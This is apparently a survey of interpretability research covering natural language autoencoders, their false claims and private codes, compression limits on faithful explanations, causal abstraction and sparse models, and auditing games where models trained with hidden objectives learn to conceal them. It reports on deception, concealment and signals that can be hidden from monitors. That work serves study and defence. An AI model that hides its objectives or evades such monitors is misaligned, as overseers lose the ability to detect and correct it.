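Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by rewriting the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but condensing also removes information.

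They also tested whether the explanations contained facts that should be in the activation, such as a user's occupation when the context reveals it. Scores on these tests rose during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. Meanwhile, the quality of the writing steadily declined.

Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out claims about the input text and checked them to measure confabulation. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims naming an entity and 24% of claims about a specific detail. The false claims were usually related to the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real set of royal annals that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

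Claims that appeared in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers give them more weight. This rule is useful, but the repetitions are not independent evidence, because neighbouring activations share much of their information and the same verbalizer may make the same error on all of them.

The reconstructor was less useful for finding errors. On average, deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. All these checks also concern claims about the input text. Readers can't check claims about what the model was planning or suspecting by rereading the transcript, and those claims may have a different error rate.

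### Good reconstruction from implausible text

Because the warm start teaches the verbalizer to imitate Claude's guesses, its explanations could reflect Claude more than the activation. In summer 2026, researchers tested this by training two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses, and the other from guesses they had told Claude to make implausible. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the claims each NLA made about 1,000 new texts.

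| | Ordinary guesses | Implausible guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two NLAs were almost equally good at reconstruction, although one made plausible claims roughly ten times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible while improving its reconstructions.

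One possible reason is that a little true information is enough to reconstruct much of the activation. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it made up everything else. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which is about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the input in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to use.

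Training removes some useless text. When the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every guess, it disappeared from the explanations within the first 100 of 780 training steps. But if a false claim helps the reconstructor, reinforcement learning doesn't create the same pressure to remove it.

These NLAs were for one small model and used a fifth of the documents in the original recipe, so the 7.6% is not a fair estimate for NLAs in general. The Opus 4.6 NLA was much more accurate even though its FVE was only 0.61, so a higher FVE doesn't mean a more truthful NLA.

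### Changing one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether reconstruction depends on the individual claims in an explanation. In this flip test, a language model changes one claim to a false alternative and leaves the rest of the text alone. The reconstructor then rebuilds the activations from each version. The score is the similarity between the rebuilt and original activations, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If changing the claim lowers the score by more than a set threshold, Dingeto calls the claim grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it.

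The edits need to be small. One model Dingeto tried for making them often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims seem about seven times more likely to be grounded. The model Dingeto used for the final results changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time.

Dingeto applied the test to 1,517 specific claims from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10).

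More than 2% of the claims may have been true, because a claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction. Replacing a false claim with another false one may also make little difference. The 2% is a lower bound on the share of claims that were grounded, because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a control test with a topic that was certainly in the activation, the method recovered it only 28% of the time.

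Other changes to the text had much larger effects:

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor therefore depends on the meaning of the whole passage but hardly at all on most individual facts. Many of those facts may not have been in the activation. Simple probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general topic, so the verbalizer may be adding details that it cannot read from the activation.

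### When false words carry information

Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on made-up stories. Each story fills in a template, so the right answer is always known. In the example below, the explanation scored 0.94 for an activation taken before the story mentions the character's activity or what she finds.

| Claim in the explanation | In the story | Drop in score when flipped |
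|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | Forest | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | Juggle, not yet mentioned | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | Bead, not yet mentioned | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false claims and hardly at all on the only true one. The verbalizer and reconstructor seem to have developed a code in which words such as "market" and "mirror" carry information unrelated to their usual meanings. Similar codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

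To check that the code was private, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% with the original reconstructor to 8–23% with the new one. True claims that had been grounded stayed grounded, which would not have happened if the new reconstructor were simply worse.

The paraphrase and translation checks might miss this kind of code. If "market" stands for something else, translating it as "marché" could leave the code intact. Swapping in an independent reconstructor is therefore a better test, but it requires training another model.

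It is unclear how common such codes are in NLAs for real language models. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a test in which an outside model reworded explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The typical rewording changed the reconstruction only 2.1% as much as swapping in the explanation of a different activation. This is good evidence against a private vocabulary, but it doesn't rule out a code that uses false claims.

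### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Denamganaï also tested whether an explanation can help someone choose between a true account of an activation and a false one. The test used the reconstructor instead of a person. The reconstructor turned each account into an activation, and the test selected the account whose activation was closer to the original. This should be easier than a person's task, because people can't compare an account with the activation itself.

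The true account won all 320 comparisons when the false accounts were explanations of other activations, but only 60.2% of comparisons when they were copies of the true account with one claim changed. The second result could be chance, since with 35 conversations its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%.

The reconstructor was more sensitive to a change of wording than to a change that made a true claim false. On average, making a claim false, in one case by changing only "trademark" to "copyright", increased the angle between the rebuilt and original activations by 0.06 degrees, whereas a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

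Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's own explanations were true, but such explanations contain many false claims. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false accounts, which would push the result towards 50%. The finding would be stronger if someone had first checked each original claim against the conversation.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that no reconstruction score can fully solve this problem. They consider the explanation that an activation fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second describes its role. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second won't lower the score, and replacing it with a false account of the activation's purpose might not either.

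They contrast reconstruction with the experiments on circuits. Lindsey and colleagues claimed that Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first working out that the state is Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the claim had been wrong, the experiment could have shown it. Reconstruction includes no comparable test, where a false account of an activation's role would predict the wrong behaviour.

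Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that words about an activation's role can still affect the reconstruction. They argue that those words raise the score if they bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original, whether or not they are true. This is a convincing argument about what the score can establish, but it doesn't show that the explanations are usually false, which is a question for experiments.

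### Evidence that the text has real content

Some of the best evidence for NLAs comes from editing their explanations and using the edits to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the "grab it" couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used. At the line break, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation at the line break. When they made this addition strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time it used "mouse" or "house" instead.

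The edit might only have made the model more likely to write words that appeared in it. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

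Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments link the activation to the model's choice, but not that they reveal a belief about rewards. The model might respond the same way to a written instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiments also test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. A reconstructor that turns "mouse" into a useful direction could change the rhyme even if the verbalizer was wrong about the rabbit. The evidence that the model planned the rabbit rhyme is stronger because Lindsey and colleagues had used a different method to find the same kind of plan in another Claude model.

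Secret words can test whether a verbalizer does more than copy the text. Researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a word without ever saying it, then check whether the word appears in the NLA's explanations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tried this with twelve such models, using verbalizers trained on the original models before fine-tuning. The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of token positions. The verbalizers could not have copied it from the text, but they might have guessed it from the hints.

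In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead gave the verbalizer the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. This recovered the secret word for most of their models. Further training on such differences improved the results, including on models not used in that training.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for knowledge that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a piece of prose, or the native language of someone writing in English. They worded each question in 32 ways, and for almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the original document.

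The explanations must therefore have contained information that Qwen had picked up but could not use when asked directly. This information could also be found in the documents, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the documents. An NLA may be most useful in this way when the model under study reports what it knows less well than the auditor reads the same text.

### Rewarding true claims

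One way to reduce false claims is to reward the verbalizer for accuracy as well as reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 score explanations from 1 to 9 by checking them against the preceding text and several possible continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims because its explanations became vaguer. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the version trained for accuracy described an academic event, probably at a university.

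The researchers got better results by adding the reward only for a final 50 steps, after 500 steps of ordinary training. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. But the NLA became worse at detecting concepts that they had added to the activations.

Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA also reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted summary of activations from earlier positions. It beat the original recipe on most of their tests, but it was no better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

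More training did not always help either. Every test score improved during the first 100 steps. Reconstruction kept improving after that, but the scores for identifying a text's historical period and for describing how the model solved a maths problem later fell. Anyone deciding when to stop training an NLA should therefore track the tests relevant to its intended use as well as the FVE.

The accuracy reward doesn't cover claims about the model's inner state. The judge can't check these claims, so its instructions are to neither add nor subtract points for them. The verbalizer could therefore learn to describe the text accurately and still be wrong about what the model is doing with it, and more training with the same reward won't fix this.

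### Rebuilding the text or changing the model

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, separate reading an activation from answering questions about it. Their method, AVPO, tries to reproduce the source text from the activation. A different model then answers questions using only the reproduced text. If an answer is wrong, an auditor can check whether the information was missing from that text. The table gives average scores, out of 1, for using activations from Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about short texts.

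| Method | Overall topic | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| LatentQA | 0.422 | 0.527 |
| UAV, the best earlier method tested | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| AVPO with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, writing the text | 0.625 | 0.623 |

AVPO recovered more information, but 37% of its texts were highly repetitive. It is also meant to recover the model's input text, which an auditor with the transcript already has. Accurate recovery is useful for testing what an activation contains, but it doesn't explain how the model interprets that text.

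Dingeto proposes RECAP, a method that changes the model instead of the verbalizer. It adds a task during training so that simple probes can always read chosen facts from the model's activations. In the small model Pythia-160M, the share of true words in a new verbalizer's explanations rose from 6% to about 45%. An independent probe was even better at identifying which of the verbalizer's claims were true.

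RECAP covers only facts that someone chose in advance, and developers have to include it in training. When Dingeto continued training the model without the extra task, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. Changing the activation also barely affected the model's behaviour in Dingeto's tests, so the model seemed to make little use of these facts.

### Testing a claim about what the model is doing

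Šekrst and Geld suggest routinely using the editing experiments to check claims about the model's own processing. They would list these claims separately from those that only identify the activation, and mark them as hypotheses until they pass the check.

An auditor could test the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news by changing it to "deciding to state bad news bluntly" and passing both versions through the reconstructor. If the two rebuilt activations are the same, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the claim. If they differ, the auditor can steer the model with the difference and check whether its replies become blunter.

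Blunter replies would be evidence that the direction affects how the model delivers bad news. To connect this to the original explanation, the auditor should also check that the same edit has less effect at positions where the NLA did not mention softening. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because steering worked only about half the time even in the rabbit example.

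## Whether intelligibility must cost faithfulness

Every unit so far has lost some accuracy in becoming readable. This could be a fault of current methods or a limit that applies to any method.

### The compression argument

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that size limits how faithful a readable explanation can be. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person wants an explanation of about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and so less than a billionth of the model's size. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model.

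Whether a short explanation can be faithful depends on whether the model's computation has a short description, not on the model's size alone. A million digits that repeat "01" can be described in one sentence, while a million coin flips generally can't. Suppose a one-sentence rule correctly predicts a model's answers on 99% of a million inputs. If the 10,000 exceptions have no pattern, recording which inputs they are takes about ten kilobytes. If the exceptions are all the inputs in French, adding a few words to the rule covers them.

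Hendrycks and Hiscott expect that a faithful explanation often won't be simple enough to understand, because much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right. They add that these are often the cases where risks arise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism makes the opposite assumption, that people can understand the algorithms that let a network generalise to new inputs. They present this as a conjecture, and think mechanistic interpretability is intractable if it is false. Both sides could be right about different parts of a model. For example, a short rule might describe how a model looks up the name of a London borough, even though no short rule generates the names themselves.

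Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, had made a more moderate version of the argument. They use "completeness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes a system's operation. A more complete explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They consider completeness difficult, but not impossible, to combine with readability. They advise offering explanations at several levels of detail and judging a method along the whole curve from most readable to most complete.

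Which of two methods better predicts a model's answers can depend on how many parts their explanations use. Method A might predict 70% of the answers with ten parts and 75% with a hundred, while method B predicts 50% with ten and 95% with a hundred. Gilpin and colleagues warn that human ratings favour simple descriptions, so researchers who rely on those ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They also consider it unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limitations users can't understand.

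### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. Given 10, 30, 32 and 31, the head puts about 73% of its attention on 32, 21% on 31 and 6% on 30, so the model outputs 32.

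Gross and colleagues then used the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each model. The longest proof runs the model on every input and needs no explanation at all. The shorter ones save work as follows:

1. The head outputs a weighted average, so two wrong numbers together can't mislead the model more than the worse of them could alone. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.
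2. Attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the shortest proofs treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group.
3. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes whatever would hurt the model most, and counts an input as correct only if the model would still get it right.

The third step is an ablation that uses the worst possible replacement value instead of zero or an average. The table gives averages over the 151 models, with the last two columns rounded to powers of two. Unexplained values are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully.

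| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also simplify attention and the direct path from input to output | 28.3% | 2 million | 8,000 |

Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation and guaranteed less. The last two proofs took about the same amount of computation, partly because Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to handle the copying step. Among proofs of equal length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention depended more purely on size, so a more faithful explanation did lead to a better guarantee.

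An explanation can be mostly true even when its guarantee is low. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of attention that depends on a number's position, average accuracy hardly changed, but a proof must allow for the worst that this part could do. Such allowances add up quickly. A hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1.0 if they all point the same way, but usually to only about 0.1 if their directions are random. When Gross and colleagues approximated four of the model's weight tables separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

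They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why small errors don't build up. If so, making an explanation intelligible sacrifices the most faithfulness when someone needs a guarantee, and less when they only want to know how the model usually works. Guarantees may be even harder to get for larger models, since the models studied had one layer and a task with a known solution.

### Better explanations at no extra cost

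The compression argument limits how good an explanation of a given length can be, but existing explanations may be far from that limit. The proofs show how large the gap can be. For example, if one part of a model adds 10 to the right answer's score when the largest number is odd and nothing when it is even, and another part does the reverse, the total is always 10. But a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst case, which raised the third proof's guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

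Choosing a different unit can have a similar effect. In the study by Dey and colleagues, principal components did better than neurons on both readability and completeness. Arora and colleagues got much smaller circuits just by measuring neurons at a different point in the MLP. In either case, someone who used the worse option would have overestimated how much faithfulness must be given up for readability.

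Short descriptions can also work well on structured tasks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* substitutes a single equation for the process that builds a network's representation of an input. The equation pairs a vector for each item with a vector for its role, such as "doctor" with "subject", and adds the pairs together. The substitution changed the networks' behaviour little. Editing the roles could make a model treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

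This is evidence for explanatory optimism, but the equation is less simple than it looks. Its vectors contain many learned numbers, and the original network still has to turn the representation into an answer.

### Training a model to be simpler

Researchers can also change the model so that a short explanation fits it better. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

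They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else mean-ablated. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

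The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit led to a correct prediction of when the model would fail. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. If it needed an average above 0.15 to choose two, then two open brackets in ten tokens would be enough, at 0.2, but two in forty would give only 0.05. The model should therefore wrongly choose one bracket in long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the circuit's small size, because an explanation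 can be short without predicting anything new.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. When the total number of weights was fixed, making a model sparser gave simpler circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, but they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day.

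Sparse training may make even individual weights interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

This work explains a model built to be interpretable, but most people need to explain a model that already exists. As a first step, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the two models share some usable information,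 but not that they use the same circuits.

### When the mapping does the work

Researchers can use causal abstraction, a theory of when a network carries out a simpler algorithm, to make a short explanation appear perfectly faithful without changing the model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends the theory as a way to avoid "just-so" stories about models.

To apply the method, a researcher writes down an algorithm and trains a reversible mapping from the network's activations to new coordinates, some of which stand for a step in the algorithm. The researcher copies the values of those coordinates from one input to another, converts the result back into an activation and runs the rest of the network. The score is how often the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same swap.

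Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping between an algorithm and a network can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm fits almost any network perfectly. Their main assumptions are that each layer's activations differ for every input, that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network solves the task.

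The mapping can make the test succeed by computing the algorithm's steps itself. For example, the claim might be that a network adds 27 and 64 by working out whether to carry a 1. Because this input has its own activation, the mapping can identify the input, compute that the carry is 1 and store the carry in a coordinate. Changing that 1 to a 0 gives a combination that no real input produces, "27 plus 64 without a carry". The mapping can send that combination to any activation that makes the network answer 81. The claim then passes the test perfectly, even if the network adds in some other way.

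Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice with the indirect-object task. Their algorithm checks which of two orders the names are in, then outputs the matching name. With a flexible mapping, it fitted language models with random weights 100% of the time, although those models could not do the task.

The explanation here is the algorithm together with the mapping, and only the algorithm is short. The explanation seems to escape the compression argument only if the mapping is left out of its length. Feature circuits that include error terms raise the same problem.

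Several restrictions make the test informative again:

- **A simpler mapping.** A rotation can't recognise individual inputs and look up their answers. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations and similar linear mappings, the fit roughly followed the model's own progress during training.
- **New inputs.** With a flexible mapping and names that had not appeared in its training data, the score was low.
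- **A control network.** As with SAE features, a good score means little if random weights do as well as trained ones.

Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how flexible the mapping should be, since some networks may really store information in complicated ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the theory but agree that any claim about which algorithm a network runs depends on the mappings allowed. They suggest choosing mappings by how well the resulting explanation generalises and predicts. In their main example, a network judges whether two pairs of objects match in the same way. No groups of neurons corresponded to the steps of the expected algorithm, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal those steps.

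*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear mapping can mislead, by joining two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. This generalizes the problem Makelov and colleagues found with patching. In one test, a linear mapping seemed to show that a model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, which no competent model of English should do.

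A more plausible case was the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. A mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation found a "carry" feature that changed the tens digit as expected. But ablating its two dimensions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so accuracy hardly depended on the feature even though it could control the answer. Ablating random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%, which suggests the feature's two dimensions may contribute slightly. Other parts of the model may also have compensated for their loss. Ablation is therefore a useful but not decisive addition to a swapping test.

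### What to aim for

Researchers who accept all these results still disagree about what to do next. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by one of the researchers behind the sparse models, argues for trying to understand networks completely. It compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave wrong assumptions in place for a long time. Someone who knows why a safety method works can also better predict when it will fail, which matters if future models are very different from today's.

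The post acknowledges that complete understanding may be impossible and that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests its author can think of. It proposes building a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and using the lessons to attempt the next one.

One commenter on the post says full understanding is unattainable because a model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. Narrowing the question doesn't completely solve this, since a perfect answer also has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change that answer. Self-repair in the indirect-object circuit is an example of such structure. The commenter still supports most of the research, so the dispute seems to be more about the goal than about which experiments to run.

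Hendrycks and Hiscott would put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability. They compare AI models to the weather and the mind, which scientists study through large-scale patterns instead of tracing every molecule or neuron. They also point to the field's poor record. In one example, a months-long study of a 70-billion-parameter model found a circuit that worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. They prefer representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons.

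Their point about rare cases is a good reason not to rely on a short explanation for safety. The case for their alternative is weaker, because a pattern across many neurons is also a unit of explanation. It can leave out exceptions and, like the carry feature, it can control an output that the model normally produces by other means. Their claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" also looks too strong now that researchers have used circuits to predict failures.

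The pragmatic view is that an explanation is good if it helps with a task, such as detecting harmful requests, more than simpler methods do. This standard doesn't require a definition of full understanding, and it exposes methods that produce attractive explanations of no practical use. But a false explanation can be useful for a while. Another commenter on the ambitious post warns that if developers train a model against whatever signal a method detects, the model may learn to hide the signal. In that case, success on today's task is weak evidence that the method will keep working.

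Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat usefulness as one of several virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take their list from the philosophy of science and consider three virtues the most important for choosing between explanations:

- **Simplicity** can mean naming few parts, having a short description, or being the output of a short program.
- **Fruitfulness** is how well the explanation predicts data that was not available when someone proposed it. Usefulness on a task belongs here.
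- **Being hard to vary** means that no small change would improve the balance between fit and complexity.

For the last of these, they score an explanation as the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus its complexity. If both are in bits, an exception that takes 20 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. If an exception passes this test, the original explanation was too simple. The flexible mappings for the indirect-object task do badly by these standards because they are complex and fail on new names. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly because these account for both accuracy and length.

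The framework is more useful for identifying bad explanations than for choosing between good ones. The three kinds of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently, and a description's length depends on what the reader already knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give no general rule for weighing one virtue against another. An auditor worried about rare failures and a scientist looking for general principles could both apply the framework correctly and prefer different explanations of the same model.

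## What happened when auditors relied on these units

An auditor is a person or AI agent who investigates a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. When researchers already know what an auditor should find, they can measure how useful a unit of explanation is by comparing auditors who have it with auditors who don't. Learned features and descriptions in words have been disappointing in most of these comparisons, although NLAs have contributed to some real findings about Claude.

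### Cues that nobody mentioned

Image classifiers often learn shortcuts, such as recognising a disease from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help people notice a shortcut they don't already suspect. They altered training images so that a cue (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) appeared with one class. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images it had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as defective if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10%.

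They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one group about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw heatmaps of important pixels, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, which tests concepts that people choose. The table gives median ratings.

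| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants rejected the defective model only when they had both the warning and the TCAV scores. Without the warning, those who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the defective model one point lower than the normal one. They may have noticed something, but the defective model's median rating was still 3, the middle of the scale.

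TCAV can find only the concepts on the list it is given. In tests on X-ray models, Adebayo and colleagues found no significant difference between normal and defective models in the scores for ordinary clinical concepts. Adding the tag to the list revealed the problem, but TCAV had trouble detecting the blurred background even when it was listed. Heatmaps often gave false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that didn't use it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations on unknown shortcuts and gives a more favorable assessment of some methods.

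An SAE doesn't need anyone to propose a concept first, so its features might alert an auditor to something unexpected.

### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this kind of discovery with an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a secret objective and other teams try to find it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

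*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four human teams found the objective. People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so researchers have used AI agents to find out what each tool contributes. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and the search engine were both key to winning. In one published example, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by experiment.

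However, agents using the SAE succeeded when it had been trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed when its training data left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE was mainly working as a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

The researchers replayed the auditing game with an SAE and an NLA, both trained only on ordinary text. The SAE did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented reward-model bias. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data. Typically, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found NLA explanations that described it as a known bias of reward models.

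The NLA had an advantage, though, because its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on the invented documents. Its explanations may have come partly from that training rather than from the activations. An auditor with access to the model could make the same copy, so the advantage is realistic, but it weakens the evidence that the explanations came from the activations alone. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models.

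Searching the training data could also work better than interpreting the model. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they often found them almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly looked there. The NLA mainly helped agents connect odd habits to their causes, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

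### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Results from one model may not apply to others, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle loyalty to Russia and scepticism about AI regulation. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

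The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

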